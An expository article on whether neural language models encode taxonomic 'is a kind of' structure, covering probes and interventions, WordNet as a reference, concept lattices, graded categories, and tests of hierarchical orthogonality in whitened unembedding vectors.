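# Hierarchical and taxonomic structure in neural representations

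## What it would mean for a network to have learned a taxonomy

A taxonomy arranges concepts by the relation "is a kind of". A dog is a kind of mammal, and a mammal is a kind of animal. In each pair, the more general concept is the parent concept and the more specific one is the child concept. Linguists call them the hypernym and the hyponym. Plants belong to a separate branch. The relation runs one way, since many mammals are not dogs even though every dog is a mammal. It also chains, so if dogs are mammals and mammals are animals, then dogs are animals. Zoology has the best-known taxonomy, and WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns in the same way.

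A language model learns what it knows about dogs and mammals by predicting the next word in a very large collection of documents, without being given a taxonomy. Researchers have found traces of the relation "is a kind of" in the internal representations of such models, but how to interpret them is an open question. The network might have a discrete ontology, meaning a taxonomy with definite class membership and a definite order of inclusion, or it might have only graded similarity, with dog near mammal and mammal near animal but no boundaries between classes. Psychologists have debated human categories in much the same terms since Allan Collins and Ross Quillian's 1969 work on how the mind organizes them.

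### From text to vectors to predictions

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each: a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta that turns up often in this research, has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their results to what was there already. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

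$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms.

The vector at a given layer is the model's representation of the token at that layer. In "she ate a hot dog" the vector for "dog" starts out the same as in "she walked the dog". Attention then adds information from "hot", and the two vectors become different. So a model has a separate representation of "dog" for each layer and context, and a finding about taxonomy holds for the layer where researchers measured it. Networks that process images also build up vectors layer by layer, starting from pixels.

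After the last layer the model has to turn a vector into a prediction. It keeps an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary, about 256,000 of them in Google's Gemma, and compares each one with the final state $\lambda(x)$ that it has computed for the text $x$. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax function then converts the dot products into probabilities. In the notation of Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, it is

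$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y')\right)}.$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the denominator makes the scores sum to one. After "a beagle is a kind of", a good model's final state has a larger dot product with the vector for "dog" than with the vector for "plant". Dividing the probability of one word by that of another cancels the denominator:

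$$\frac{P(\text{dog} \mid x)}{P(\text{cat} \mid x)} = \exp\left(\lambda(x)^\top \left(\gamma(\text{dog}) - \gamma(\text{cat})\right)\right).$$

The relative odds of two words therefore depend only on the final state and on the difference between their unembedding vectors.

The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths as well as their directions. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for opposite ones. Moving along one of two orthogonal vectors doesn't change the dot product with the other. In spaces this large, unrelated directions are usually close to orthogonal. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) reports that two unrelated directions in a model with seven billion parameters typically have a cosine of only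 about ±0.017. A near-right angle between two vectors therefore has to be compared with chance before it can be interpreted.

Most of the evidence comes from two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from representations. They might collect the vectors for several hundred nouns, label each noun as animal or not, fit a linear rule, and test it on nouns that were not used to fit it. In an intervention, researchers change a representation while the model runs, for instance by adding a multiple of some "animal" direction, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

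A good probe score shows that information is present in the vector, but as Barez and colleagues stress, later layers may never use it. The probe may also have picked up a correlate, such as how common a word is. One standard precaution is to run a control task, which means retraining the probe on random labels and subtracting that accuracy from the original score. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, such as removing a direction, but this can damage neighboring concepts and can leave a second copy of the same information untouched.

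### Five tests

"The model has learned that a dog is a mammal" can mean at least five things. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What has to hold | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Related concepts have nearby representations | Dog lies nearer to mammal than to plant |
| Direction | The representation shows which concept includes the other | Mammal includes dog; dog does not include mammal |
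| Inheritance | Properties of the parent carry over to the child | Given a new fact about mammals, the model applies it to dogs |
| Definite membership | A thing is in the class or out of it | A dog and a whale are equally mammals |
| Use | The model's output depends on the structure | Move dog from mammal to plant inside the model, and its answers about dogs follow |

Closeness is the easiest to measure. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025), which compares models trained with and without images, uses a typical procedure. It takes a concept's similarity to its child concepts and subtracts its average similarity to four random concepts that are not its children. The result can be positive without any notion of kinds, because words for dogs and words for mammals appear in the same documents. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry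 in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the tree-like layout of representations to such patterns. Words can also be close for reasons other than kind, as "dog" and "bone" are, an example from Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*.

Distances between concepts can match a taxonomy exactly without showing which concept includes which, because the cosine of dog with mammal is the same as the cosine of mammal with dog. If a network's distances matched the steps in the tree, dog would be one step from mammal, two from animal and four from plant (up through mammal and animal to organism, then down). All of these distances would stay the same if the tree were redrawn with dog at the top instead of organism. Mammal would then fall under dog and animal under mammal, as if all animals were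 mammals and all mammals were dogs. The network would pass the closeness test but fail the direction test, since its distances fix the shape of the tree but not which concept belongs at the top.

Gangloff found a real case of this in mathematics, where definitions settle which concept includes which. He built a vector for each concept by averaging over many texts about it. The vectors tracked the distance between two mathematical structures but did no better than chance at showing which one includes the other. Yet a probe on the same models could distinguish objects that belong to a structure from objects that belong only to its parent. The models had information that the concept vectors missed, so a failed direction test can reflect a limit of the measurement rather than of the model. A proper test of direction must treat the two members of a pair differently. For instance, Diera and Scherp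 (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, train a probe to distinguish pairs such as dog and animal, where the second word is more general, from pairs such as dog and beagle, where it is more specific.

Inheritance is a property of a network's behavior. Rodriguez and colleagues asked four models, with two to nine billion parameters, questions such as whether corgis are daxable, given that dogs are. "Daxable" is a made-up word, so the models could not have memorized the answer. They answered correctly for 79 to 90 percent of 4,032 pairs of concepts, half of which were true parent-child pairs, so guessing would give 50 percent. They also mostly answered "no", correctly, when the question switched to a different made-up property. The results favor taxonomy, with two reservations. First, the false pairs used things outside the category and never reversed a true pair, so the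 score doesn't show whether the models distinguish parent from child. Second, the models were more likely to say yes when the two concepts were more alike. People behave similarly. In experiments that the psychologist Steven Sloman published in 1998, participants were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds.

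A looser kind of inference extends a property from one concept to another at the same level, such as from robins to sparrows. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on facts about invented entities make this kind of inference, more strongly within a category than across categories. This is weaker evidence of a learned taxonomy than inheritance is, because a network can do it without representing any parent concept.

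Sloman's penguins also show why definite membership needs its own test. A penguin is an atypical bird but still a bird, so definite classes are compatible with some grading. In a discrete ontology, however, a non-member can't count as more of a bird than a member does, and similarity can rank them that way. Rodriguez and colleagues used one similarity measure based on people's judgments of which of three things is the odd one out. On that measure, a penguin scores 0.82 for similarity to birds and a bee scores 0.92, so any cutoff that includes the penguin also includes the bee.

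Park and colleagues give the definite ideal a mathematical form. Suppose some direction $v$ stands for "animal" and nothing else. Adding $\alpha v$ to the final state should make animal words more likely without favoring dogs over cats. By the formula for relative odds, this step multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by

$$\exp\left(\alpha\, v^\top \left(\gamma(\text{dog}) - \gamma(\text{cat})\right)\right),$$

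which equals 1 only if "dog" and "cat" have the same dot product with $v$. The same goes for every other pair of animal words. So all animal words must share one value and, with a suitable choice of origin, all other words must have the value zero: a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog is. (A related argument leads to hierarchical orthogonality, the prediction that a parent's vector is at right angles to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's.) Park and colleagues do not expect training to deliver this exactly. They expect animal words to scatter around one value and other words around zero, with a scatter much smaller than the gap between the two. For a real network, then, definite membership comes down to how wide the gap is compared with the scatter, and to whether any bees end up on the wrong side.

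The strongest claim is that the network uses the structure. This does not imply the other claims, since a model's output can depend on a structure that is merely graded, and a probe alone cannot support it. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, report that in Qwen3 14B they could often read a concept's parent from its representation, but pushing the representation toward a different parent seldom changed the model's answer. Rodriguez and colleagues located a part of the representation that governs the yes-or-no answer about daxable things and swapped it between prompts. With pairs chosen by the odd-one-out measure, the answer changed as predicted in 80 to 85 percent of cases. When they limited the swap to cases where kind and similarity conflict: untypical members and nonmembers that resemble members, the figure fell to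 between 63 and 67 percent, so what drives the answer in these models mixes kind with similarity. The drop was smaller with a second measure of similarity, based on how words occur in text.

The difference between the tests matters in practice to anyone who reads or edits a model's internal concepts. If an "animal" direction marks only closeness, a monitor that watches it may also respond to leashes and veterinarians. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often claim a model has a concept when they have shown only that a probe predicts a label. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) moved things into new categories in Llama 2, an older model from Meta, and tested whether their properties changed too. For example, if a cobra became a kind of dog, the model should have said that it barks. Retraining the model on the new fact made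 it name the new category 98 percent of the time, but it got only 23 percent of the properties that should have changed right, about what guessing would give. The best of the three methods, which stated the new category in the prompt, reached 47 percent. People asked to imagine the same changes scored 86 percent. An editor who checks only the category label will therefore think an edit has worked even when the model still gets most of the new properties wrong.

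## Choosing the taxonomy to test against

All of these tests compare a network with a taxonomy that somebody wrote down, so the result depends on which taxonomy the tester picks. Suppose a model's vector for "bat" lies close to its vector for "robin". That looks like a mistake if the taxonomy puts bats with dogs under mammal, but it is partly right if the taxonomy also has a class of flying animals. Testers have to make this choice for ordinary nouns, but not in mathematics, where definitions determine the taxonomy, or in experiments that use an invented taxonomy, which the experimenters know exactly.

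### WordNet and its faults

The usual choice is WordNet, which the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues at Princeton University began in 1985. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of words with one shared meaning, such as "dog", "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris". A word with two meanings belongs to two synsets. "Is a kind of" links lead from each noun synset to a more general one, and every chain of these links ends at the same root, "entity". Individuals such as New York have a separate kind of link, because New York is an instance of a city, not a kind of city.

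The chains are longer than everyday speech would suggest. The chain from dog runs through canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate to animal, so dog is four steps from mammal and seven from animal, instead of one and two. *Roget's Thesaurus as a Lexical Resource for Natural Language Processing* (2012) notes that such hierarchies seldom go beyond 10 or 12 levels, and that the deepest ones usually contain technical distinctions. Few people ever say "chordate", and Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed in 1976 that people mostly name things at a middle level, usually calling a beagle "a dog", for example. A model's training text therefore mentions dogs and animals often and chordates rarely, so a test that counts every link equally gives a lot of weight to rare words. Testing dog directly against animal avoids this problem but doesn't check whether the levels in between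 are in the right order.

A synset can also have several parents. In WordNet's source file for animals, Princeton University (2011) lists "recombinant" under both cell and organism. Taken literally, the two links make every recombinant both a cell and an organism, but the same file defines it as "a cell or organism" in which genetic recombination has occurred. *Some Ontological Principles for Designing Upper Level Lexical Resources* objects to this practice more generally. WordNet has apple under both fruit and food, and person under both living thing and causal agent, but the two links in each pair express different relations. An apple is a fruit regardless of its use, but it is food because people eat it. The paper proposes keeping "is a kind of" for concepts that share a standard of identity, meaning a standard for when something counts as the same thing, and using other links for the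 rest.

Outright errors in WordNet are a smaller worry. *Some Semantic Corrections and Additions to WordNet 1.7* lists 335 corrections to the noun links, 120 of them deletions. *Conceptual Analysis of Lexical Taxonomies* reports 66,027 noun synsets in the previous version, so if the list is nearly complete, such errors should rarely determine a test's result.

Words with several senses cause more trouble, because WordNet separates senses and a single vector for a word doesn't. *Taxonomy Enrichment with Text and Graph Vector Representations* (2022) examines methods for adding new words to WordNet. Given "latakia", which is both a tobacco and a port city, the system found only the tobacco sense. For "emeritus", it proposed "professor" where WordNet has "retiree". "Professor" counts as an error too, though many readers would accept it.

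### Trees, graphs and lattices

In a tree, every concept except the root has exactly one parent. There is only one path between any two concepts, which makes distances easy to define, but apple has to go under either fruit or food. A directed graph can keep both links. Two concepts may then have several paths between them and several closest common ancestors, so the tester needs a rule for choosing among them. A concept lattice also allows several parents, but any two concepts have exactly one closest common ancestor (their join) and one most general common descendant (their meet).

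Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, builds such lattices from a table of objects and attributes. Here is a small one:

| | Gives milk | Has feathers | Flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | yes | no | no |
| Bat | yes | no | yes |
| Robin | no | yes | yes |
| Penguin | no | yes | no |

For a set of objects $A$, let $A'$ be the attributes that all of them have. For a set of attributes $B$, let $B'$ be the objects that have all of them. A formal concept is a pair $(A, B)$ with $A' = B$ and $B' = A$. Dog and bat share only "gives milk", and no other animal in the table gives milk, so {dog, bat} and {gives milk} together form a concept, which we can call mammal. Dog on its own is not a concept, because its only attribute also applies to bat. One concept includes another if it has all of the other's objects or, equivalently, if the other has all of its attributes. The meet and join are

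$$(A_1,B_1)\wedge(A_2,B_2) = \left(A_1\cap A_2,\ (A_1\cap A_2)'\right),$$

$$(A_1,B_1)\vee(A_2,B_2) = \left((B_1\cap B_2)',\ B_1\cap B_2\right).$$

The meet of mammal and flying animal contains only the object they share, bat, which has the attributes of both. Their join keeps only the attributes they share. Since they share none, the join contains all four animals, including the penguin, which is neither a mammal nor a flier. Bat has two parents in this lattice. If we delete the column for flying, only mammal and bird remain under the root (apart from an empty concept at the bottom), and the result is a tree, so the shape of the reference depends on which attributes we choose.

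### The lattice hypothesis

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that language models contain lattices of this kind. On this account, each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and an object has the attribute if its vector's dot product with the direction exceeds the threshold. Objects with the attribute therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary, and a concept with several attributes is the region where all the conditions hold.

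Xiong proves that directions and thresholds like these always produce a concept lattice. The thresholds turn the vectors into a yes-or-no table, and every such table produces a lattice, even a random table. Xiong describes this step as a standard result. The proof is therefore not yet evidence about language models. We still need to test whether the table and the order are the right ones.

For the tests, Xiong took five domains from WordNet: animals (7,342 objects), plants (7,704), food (2,506), events (1,009) and cognition (2,802). WordNet doesn't list attributes, so the OpenAI model GPT-4o wrote between 60 and 184 for each domain and filled in the table. Each object's vector is the model's last-layer state, averaged over the tokens of a name and then over all the synonyms in the synset. The direction for attribute $m$ is

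$$d_m = (\Sigma_+ + \Sigma_- + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average vectors of objects with and without the attribute, $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are their covariances, and $\lambda$ is a small constant for numerical stability. The formula starts from the difference between the two averages and gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot anyway. The threshold lies halfway between the two groups.

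The first test was whether the directions recover the table. Xiong scored this using F1 (maximum 100), which combines the share of predicted attributes that are correct with the share of true attributes that the method finds. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters scored 78 to 83 on animals, plants and food, and 70 to 75 on events and cognition. A cruder baseline using group averages scored 50 to 68, and a random baseline scored 45 to 50.

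The second test was whether the attributes give the right order of inclusion. Xiong describes each concept $C$ by a profile $\pi_C$, which lists its dot products with all the attribute directions, rescaled so that the profile has length one. The degree to which $A$ is a kind of $B$ is then

$$\mathrm{Inclusion}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\,\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))},$$

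with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\phi(x) = \log(1+e^x)$. This is an average of how strongly $A$ shows each attribute, weighted by how strongly $B$ shows it. Suppose the only attributes are "breathes" and "barks", dog has the profile (0.71, 0.71) and animal has (0.71, −0.71). The inclusion of dog in animal is then 0.67, and that of animal in dog is 0.50. A cosine would be the same both ways. With 100 attributes, however, a typical entry in a profile is only about 0.1, so all scores fall within a few hundredths of one half. The measure can rank pairs, but it doesn't give anything like full membership.

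These are the F1 scores for predicting WordNet's order:

| Model and method | Animals | Plants | Food | Events | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, attribute directions | 77.1 | 70.4 | 75.4 | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, averages | 66.7 | 63.8 | 55.7 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 7B, attribute directions | 75.1 | 71.4 | 75.6 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 7B, averages | 63.4 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 55.6 | 53.4 |
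| Mistral 7B, attribute directions | 72.1 | 57.1 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| Mistral 7B, averages | 64.9 | 60.5 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 52.6 |

The attribute directions do better in 14 of the 15 comparisons, all except plants in Mistral 7B. The random baseline scored between 33 and 51. This suggests the attributes carry information about which concept includes which, though even the best score is far from a definite order. Part of the agreement may also come from GPT-4o, since two language models can encode similar associations about which animals hunt or fly. Neither baseline uses word statistics, which could supply some of the same information.

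The evidence for meets and joins is weaker. On 200 pairs of concepts per domain, Xiong's method ranked the correct answers higher than both baselines. But for each attribute, it gives the meet the smaller of the two concepts' scores and the join the larger. Formal concept analysis does the reverse, so the meet of mammal and flying animal has the attributes of both. The method's top candidates for the meet of horse and zebra include pony, stallion and mare. Nothing is both a horse and a zebra, so this meet would be empty in a discrete ontology, and the method seems to be finding related animals instead.

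### Graded categories

The rival view is that membership in natural categories is a matter of degree, so no yes-or-no table underlies them. Mathematically, such a category is a fuzzy set, in which each object has a degree of membership between 0 and 1. *FUSE* (2025), a method for extending taxonomies, gives the example of Kobe Bryant, who is a basketball player to degree 1.0, an entrepreneur to degree 0.9 and a team owner to degree 0.1.

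Much of the evidence from people goes back to Rosch's work in the 1970s. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, and typicality strongly predicts how quickly they confirm that something belongs to a category. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis explained this by family resemblance, meaning that a typical member shares many attributes with other members and few with outsiders. Being common is not enough to make a member typical. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) gives the example of the chicken, which everyone knows but few people consider a typical bird.

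Typicality is compatible with definite classes, so evidence about membership itself matters more. In 1978, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found that people disagreed about whether borderline cases belonged to a category and sometimes changed their own answers when asked again. This is harder to reconcile with a discrete ontology, at least as a description of how people categorize.

*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) applied two of the psychologists' tests to language models, using sentences such as "a robin is a bird" and inferences from robins to all birds. The match with human judgments was modest. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) later compared more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, with human judgments. For this, Shani, Soffer and colleagues digitized the ratings from Rosch's 1973 and 1975 studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg,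 which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

Shani and colleagues first sorted each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match between clusters and categories by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. The average was about 0.45 for the input vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. The 0.45 is doubtful, because none of the input-vector scores for individual studies in the appendix is above 0.29. They then ranked the members of each category by their cosine with the category's name and compared this with human typicality. For the input vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlations in the three studies were 0.00, 0.11 and 0.08. Most of the other language models stayed below 0.2. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored much higher, at 0.35 to 0.44.

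Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of the structure inside them. They also say the models' clusters are more efficient than human categories, meaning that they balance compactness against detail better. But that result was almost guaranteed, because the clustering algorithm minimizes the same spread that the efficiency measure penalizes. The low correlations with human typicality don't show that the models have sharp classes, because their categories could be graded in some way that human typicality doesn't track.

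*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) repeated the tests with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a representation from a few active units out of a large set. It compared words by the number of active units they shared. In the paper's main model, the small Gemma 3 270M, this more interpretable measure recovered the categories no better than ordinary vectors did, and its correlations with typicality were near zero for most categories.

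Tests of models' outputs give different results. In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023), the probabilities that models assigned to category members correlated with Rosch's 1975 ranking in nearly all categories. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), models estimated how likely a member of a category is to have some feature, and individual models' estimates correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.85. Models' outputs evidently reflect a good deal of information about which features are common in a category, which is what typicality depends on in Rosch and Mervis's account.

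Researchers also find graded information inside the models when they measure along a suitable direction. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions from pairs of opposites such as soft and hard, and measured where 360 words fell on each. The positions correlated with human ratings at between 0.3 and more than 0.8, depending on the scale. None of the scales was typicality. Still, the cosine between "robin" and "bird" combines every way in which the two words are alike or different, so the near-zero correlations may come from using the cosine.

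The models' gradings do not fully match human ones, though. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of various categories. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the most popular answer made up 75 percent of the models' answers, compared with 34 percent of people's. Models and people had the same most popular answer in only five of the 14.

A test against WordNet alone can't show whether a model's classes are definite or graded, because WordNet's links have no degrees. A model that treats the penguin as a marginal bird may get the same score as one that excludes it altogether. If the tester also has typicality ratings, they can check whether the errors fall mainly on atypical members, as they would if the representation were graded.

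### What a tester has to record

The tester should first report the source of the taxonomy, including the WordNet version, any levels they removed, and whether a language model supplied labels, as in Xiong's study. They should also explain how they handled concepts with several parents. If they keep only the link from apple to fruit, a model's knowledge that apples are food counts as an error, while dropping every such concept makes the taxonomy tidier than the original.

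A tester also needs a rule for ambiguous words. Among the words in Shani and colleagues' data that appear in WordNet, the median word has two senses, but "running" has 52. The tester can drop ambiguous words, put each one in a sentence that makes its sense clear, or estimate a separate vector for each sense. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) found that separate vectors brought a model's typicality predictions closer to human rankings.

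Some concepts have names with several tokens, but an unembedding vector belongs to one token, so a test on these vectors has to leave those names out or combine their tokens' vectors somehow. Leaving them out tends to remove rare and specific concepts, and it removes different ones in different models. The items in Shani and colleagues' data, for example, average 1.65 tokens in Gemma and 2.35 in Mistral. For representations inside the model, the common solution is to average over a name's tokens. Shani and colleagues compared this with three alternatives and found it the most consistent. They also found no relation between token counts and their results.

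The prompt also affects how a model represents a word, even when the word is unambiguous and a single token. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) placed about 1,000 words in prompts that asked about, for example, their category, their sensory properties or the feelings they evoke. Each prompt moved different words' representations in different directions, and the directions varied more for abstract words than for concrete ones. Two testers with the same taxonomy and model can therefore measure different distances between dog and mammal if one uses "This is a dog" and the other asks for the conceptual category of a dog.

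## Estimating concept vectors and testing parent and child geometry

A token's unembedding vector is the same whatever the prompt. Park and colleagues' most exact prediction about these vectors is that the step from a parent concept to a child concept should be at right angles to the parent's vector. They tested this mainly on Gemma 2B, whose vectors have 2,048 entries, and got largely similar results on Llama 3 8B. Critics then produced much the same geometry from nonsense categories and from random vectors. To judge the dispute, we need to know how Park and colleagues' method turns a list of words into a vector.

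### From a list of words to a vector

The list for mammal contains every word in WordNet's synset for mammal and the synsets below it, so "dog" is on the lists for both mammal and animal. Park and colleagues added plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms, and kept only concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. That left 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. If a parent had only one child, they merged the two. If a concept had several parents, they used one.

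The next step is whitening, a linear change of coordinates. It is needed because a model's predictions don't determine the angles between its unembedding vectors. Suppose we multiply every unembedding vector $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$, and every final state $\lambda$ by the inverse of $A$'s transpose. All the dot products stay the same,

$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top (A\gamma) = \lambda^\top \gamma,$$

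so the predictions do too, but the angle between "dog" and "cat" can become almost anything. Subtracting one fixed vector from all the unembedding vectors doesn't affect predictions either, since it shifts every token's score by the same amount. A claim about right angles therefore means nothing until somebody chooses the coordinates. Park and colleagues want coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes, are at right angles. They estimate them with

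$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\left(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\right),$$

where the average and the covariance are taken over the whole vocabulary. The whitened vectors $g(y)$ have an average of zero, a variance of one in every direction and no correlations.

Whitening can change the angles between vectors drastically. Suppose the vectors in a vocabulary have only two coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 10 and 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) point almost the same way, with a cosine of 0.98. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. In Gemma, Park and colleagues found that the predicted right angles did not appear when they centered the vectors but skipped the whitening. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also reports finding no meaningful features in unwhitened unembedding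 vectors. The technique relies on the dot product between final states and unembedding vectors, so it does not show the geometry of earlier layers.

The last step is to fit a vector to each list. Let $\mu_w$ be the average of the whitened vectors on the list for concept $w$, and let $\Sigma_w$ be their covariance. The estimate is

$$\bar\ell_w = \left(\tilde g_w^\top \mu_w\right)\tilde g_w, \qquad \tilde g_w = \frac{\Sigma_w^{\dagger}\,\mu_w}{\lVert \Sigma_w^{\dagger}\,\mu_w \rVert},$$

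where $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which stands in for the inverse when a matrix has none. This is a variant of linear discriminant analysis. The direction $\tilde g_w$ is the one along which the concept's words lie farthest from the vocabulary's average, relative to their own spread. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* writes the same thing as finding the $u$ that maximizes $(u^\top \mu_w)^2 / (u^\top \Sigma_w u)$. If the words vary equally in all directions, the answer is simply their average. Park and colleagues also tried the plain average, but the words scattered more widely along it. Fifty words are far too few to estimate a covariance in 2,048 dimensions, so they used a standard correction, Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimate toward equal variance in every direction.

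### Why the theory predicts a right angle

The ideal form of definite membership, with one shared dot product for all members and zero for all other words, fixes a concept vector's direction but not its length. Without lengths we can't subtract one concept from another. Park and colleagues therefore choose the length so that the shared value equals the vector's squared length:

$$\bar\ell_w^\top g(y) = \begin{cases} \lVert \bar\ell_w \rVert^2 & \text{if } y \text{ is on the list for } w,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

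Dividing by the squared length gives a score of 1 for members and 0 for everything else.

Now consider the step from animal to mammal, $\bar\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \bar\ell_{\text{animal}}$. Words for plants or tools have a dot product of zero with it. Mammals have one value and all other animals have another, so the step represents the contrast between mammals and the rest of the animals. Adding the animal vector must not affect that contrast, which in the chosen coordinates means a right angle:

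$$\bar\ell_{\text{animal}}^\top\left(\bar\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \bar\ell_{\text{animal}}\right) = 0.$$

In hierarchical orthogonality, a child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a component perpendicular to the parent. For example, animal could be (1, 0, 0), mammal (1, 1, 0) and bird (1, 0, 1). The parent and child vectors are not themselves perpendicular. The cosine is 0.71 between animal and mammal and 0.5 between mammal and bird, because both children contain the parent vector. By the Pythagorean theorem, a child's vector is always longer than its parent's.

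Three related predictions follow. The difference between the bird and mammal vectors should be perpendicular to the animal vector, and also to the difference between the animal and plant vectors. The differences between successive levels of the hierarchy, such as organism to animal and animal to mammal, should be perpendicular to each other.

Park and colleagues also represent a set of categories, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, as a polytope, the solid figure whose corners are the categories' concept vectors. They prove that this figure is a simplex (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four) if the categories exclude each other and the model can give them any combination of probabilities. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, any movement along the line that made fish more likely would also change the odds of mammal against bird. In a triangle, moving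 toward the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side makes fish more likely without changing those odds. Ideally, when we project words onto the plane of such a triangle, all the fish words land on one point, all the bird words on another and all the mammal words on a third, but in Gemma the words form clouds.

### What the trained vectors show

Park and colleagues tested whether concept vectors carry over to new words by fitting each vector to 70 percent of the words in its list and scoring the other 30 percent. Only the held-out words are informative, because the formula for the vector's length forces the training words' average score to be exactly 1. The held-out words scored close to 1 for most concepts, and random words scored close to 0. The held-out words also scored close to 0 when the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might receive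 the vector for "Tuesday".

A few dozen examples are enough to find something that the words in most WordNet categories share. But the test is easier than it looks, for two reasons. First, the lists contain plurals and capitalized forms, so "dog" may be in the training set and "dogs" in the test set unless the split keeps such variants together. Second, random words are easy to reject. The word "bee" would be a harder test of the bird vector than a random verb or a fragment of computer code.

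The cosines between concept vectors also follow WordNet, and siblings such as mammal and bird are clearly similar. Shuffling removes the similarity between siblings but leaves some similarity between parent and child, because the parent's word list still includes the child's words. Similarity between siblings with no words in common is therefore better evidence than similarity between parent and child that the model has learned something, although it satisfies only the closeness test.

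To test hierarchical orthogonality, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the vector from parent to child. They compared the result with two controls, one that replaced the parent with a random concept and one that kept the true parent but shuffled the unembedding vectors. They ran the tests first with complete word lists and then with a separate random 70 percent of each list, so that the sample for animal no longer contained every word in the sample for mammal.

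| Vectors and parent | Complete lists | Separate 70 percent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained vectors, true parent | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Trained vectors, random parent | far below 0 | far below 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, true parent | close to 0 | around −0.2 |

The bottom row shows the surprising result that, with complete lists, shuffled vectors pass the test as well as trained ones do. The two differ only when the lists are sampled. The results for verb concepts followed the same pattern.

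Park and colleagues also calculated how concept vectors would change the model's predictions. They took the contrast between two parents, scaled it to length one, and added it to a final state. The numbers below are the resulting changes in the log odds between pairs of words, with standard deviations over all pairs.

| Contrast added | Change for its own word pairs | Contrast within one side | Change for those word pairs |
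|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

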